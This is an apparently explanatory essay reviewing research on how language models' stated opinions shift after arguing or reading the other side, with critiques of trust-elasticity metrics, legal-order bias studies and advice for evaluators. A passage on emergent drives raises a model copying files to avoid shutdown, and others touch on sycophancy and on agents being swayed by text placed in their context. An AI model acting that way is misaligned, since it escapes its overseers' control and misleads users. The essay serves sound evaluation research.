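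Each model first rated a claim on a 7-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It then wrote a statement contradicting its position. In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning, attributed the contradicting statement to an outside source, and asked for a new rating. The source was an anonymous Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor of epidemiology or the World Health Organization. The invented evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people to a randomised trial of 8,200. The researchers tested each claim ten times with each of the 16 combinations of source and evidence.

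This partly reverses the essay experiment, since the model writes the opposing text but then reads it as someone else's. Qi and Lerman call what follows the resolution of cognitive dissonance, but use the term more loosely than Festinger did. A model that moves towards the result of a large randomised trial may just be treating it as evidence, as a sensible reader would.

They measured the shift with what they call trust elasticity, which equals (s₁ − s₀) / (a × e), where s₀ is the first rating, s₁ is the second, and a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4. The sign is set so that positive values mean movement towards the opposing statement. A two-point shift towards that statement scores 2 when the source is a Reddit user with a pilot study, but 2/16 = 0.125 when it is the World Health Organization with a randomised trial.

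| Average trust elasticity | Clearly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.728 |

All four models moved least on the clearly false claims. Qi and Lerman describe the elasticity there as near zero and the models as immune, but the formula makes the shifts look smaller than they are. A model that moved by one full point in all 16 combinations would have an average elasticity of only

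(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)² / 16 = 0.27.

Llama's 0.264 on clearly false claims could therefore mean a consistent shift of about one point. If GPT-4o's shift was also consistent, it was about 0.4 points on the false claims and 0.8 to 0.9 on the others. GPT-4o's belief that vaccines do not cause autism was firmer than its views on fasting or ice baths, but not completely fixed.

Qi and Lerman also tested whether a model's internal uncertainty was related to how far its ratings shifted, using the two models whose rating probabilities they could read. They measured certainty by how concentrated these probabilities were, from 0 (spread evenly over all seven ratings) to 1 (all on one rating), and subtracted it from the model's stated confidence to get its overconfidence. For example, a model with a stated confidence of 0.9 and a certainty of 0.6 is overconfident by 0.3. In Qwen, more overconfidence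 went with larger shifts, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The correlation was 0.45 for the exaggerated claims and −0.41 for the clearly false ones, so the relationship wasn't consistent even within Qwen.

In Llama, overconfidence had no clear relation to the shifts, but the change in the model's uncertainty between the two ratings correlated with them at 0.19. This change can't be used to predict which beliefs will move, because the researchers could calculate it only after the model had seen the opposing statement. They also treated the 16 results for each claim as separate evidence in their significance tests, although the study covered only 12 claims. The type of claim was a more useful guide to which beliefs would move. If the same holds for essays, one arguing that vaccines cause autism should shift a model's ratings less than one praising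 Putin. Testing both essays on the same model would show whether it does.

### Values and actions

Opinions about Putin or ice baths are not values in the sense defined above. To test whether arguing the other side can change a model's values, a researcher would need to have the model argue against an ethical position it reliably takes, then observe its decisions on a new problem. No published study seems to have done this.

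*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) comes closest in subject. It used 78 moral dilemmas and 17 factual questions to examine when models comply with or resist pressure in moral reasoning. It reports a "self-attribution effect" that, if the paper's explanation is right, should weaken when models are trained against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper acknowledges that 17 factual questions are limited evidence for its claim that the effects are specific to morality. Also, a model answering a dilemma is saying what someone should do, and it may behave differently when it has to make the decision itself.

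The only evidence on whether models' actions shift along with their statements comes from other kinds of context. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, for example, debates and persuasion changed the models' choices as well as their stated beliefs. The models made those choices while the earlier text was still in the context window, so the shift in choices was no more lasting than the shift in ratings.

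A direct test could have the model write either an essay arguing that companies need not tell customers about minor product faults or a control essay on another subject. The model would then get an apparently unrelated job, drafting a customer notice from a file that mentions such a fault. The researcher would record whether the notice discloses the fault and, in separate conversations, how the model rates the importance of disclosure. If only the ratings shifted, the essay would have changed what the model says about honesty but not how honestly it behaves. If both shifted, the researcher could repeat the job in new conversations with memory on to see whether the change lasted.

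### The claim that humanlike drives may emerge

Lehr and colleagues describe two commonly discussed dangers of AI, that people will use it as a weapon and that they will give it careless goals. They argue that their findings make a third danger more plausible, that AI will develop motivations of its own that conflict with humanity's. Some writers have dismissed this danger, arguing that drives evolved under pressures that AI never faced. Lehr and colleagues answer that a language model doesn't need to evolve a drive if it can pick one up from the human writing it learns from. They add that a system can behave harmfully without being conscious.

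This answer is sound, since training on human text can give a model tendencies that its developers did not choose, even without natural selection. But the argument does not depend on the Putin experiments. The experiments add one example of an unplanned, humanlike pattern, and that example is a poor match for the danger. Self-preservation would be dangerous because it might persist across many situations and guide what a system does. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin changed after it wrote a single requested essay, would have changed back in a new conversation, and did not guide any action.

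Cummins and colleagues conclude that the ratings merely reflect the model's sensitivity to general context. For the essay effect, this explanation is better supported, because the effect also appears when the user supplies the essay. It is a good argument against the claim that GPT-4o has something like a self, but a much weaker one against the safety concern. If a model copied files to avoid being shut down, that behaviour would also depend on the text in its context window, and it would be just as harmful. Sensitivity to context is also a risk in itself, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to influence its judgments.

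The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim in the preprint's abstract, that we should not assume AI will decide more rationally than human experts. In the Harvard Gazette, Banaji asked how good moral decisions would be if such systems judged guilt or innocence, or helped judges do so. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* partly answers this question. The order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's verdicts at least as much as people's, but affected GPT-5.2's less. According to the study, widespread use of a single system with consistent biases could also amplify biased decisions instead of reducing them.

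### Advice for evaluators

To find out a model's usual opinion, evaluators should ask each question many times, each time in a new conversation with memory switched off. In a single conversation, every earlier answer stays in the context window, and asking GPT-4o for one extra rating raised its verdicts by up to 1.27 points out of 10. They should also record the model's version and the date, since developers can change a model without changing its name.

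When the material has an order, half of the conversations should use the reverse order. In the legal study, GPT-4o's single ratings averaged 3.54 in one order and 4.77 in the other. The results should include this gap of 1.23 as well as the overall average of 4.16, because the average alone would hide how easily the verdict changes. The same applies to essays or arguments on two sides of a question.

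Evaluations need several prompt wordings because instructions that seem helpful can have unexpected effects. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* tested three prompts that might make the models more careful. Telling the model to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced GPT-4o's order gap by 0.32 points but had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2. Telling it to be ready to justify its verdict increased GPT-5.2's gap by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. None of the prompts removed the gap in either model. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-4o might have judged the justification prompt harmless and recommended it.

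Fresh conversations show how a model answers when no earlier text has influenced it, but people often use models partway through long conversations. To learn how an agent will judge suppliers after a day's work, an evaluator has to test it with a day's work in its context window, including memos it was told to write, and compare its choices with those it makes in a fresh conversation.
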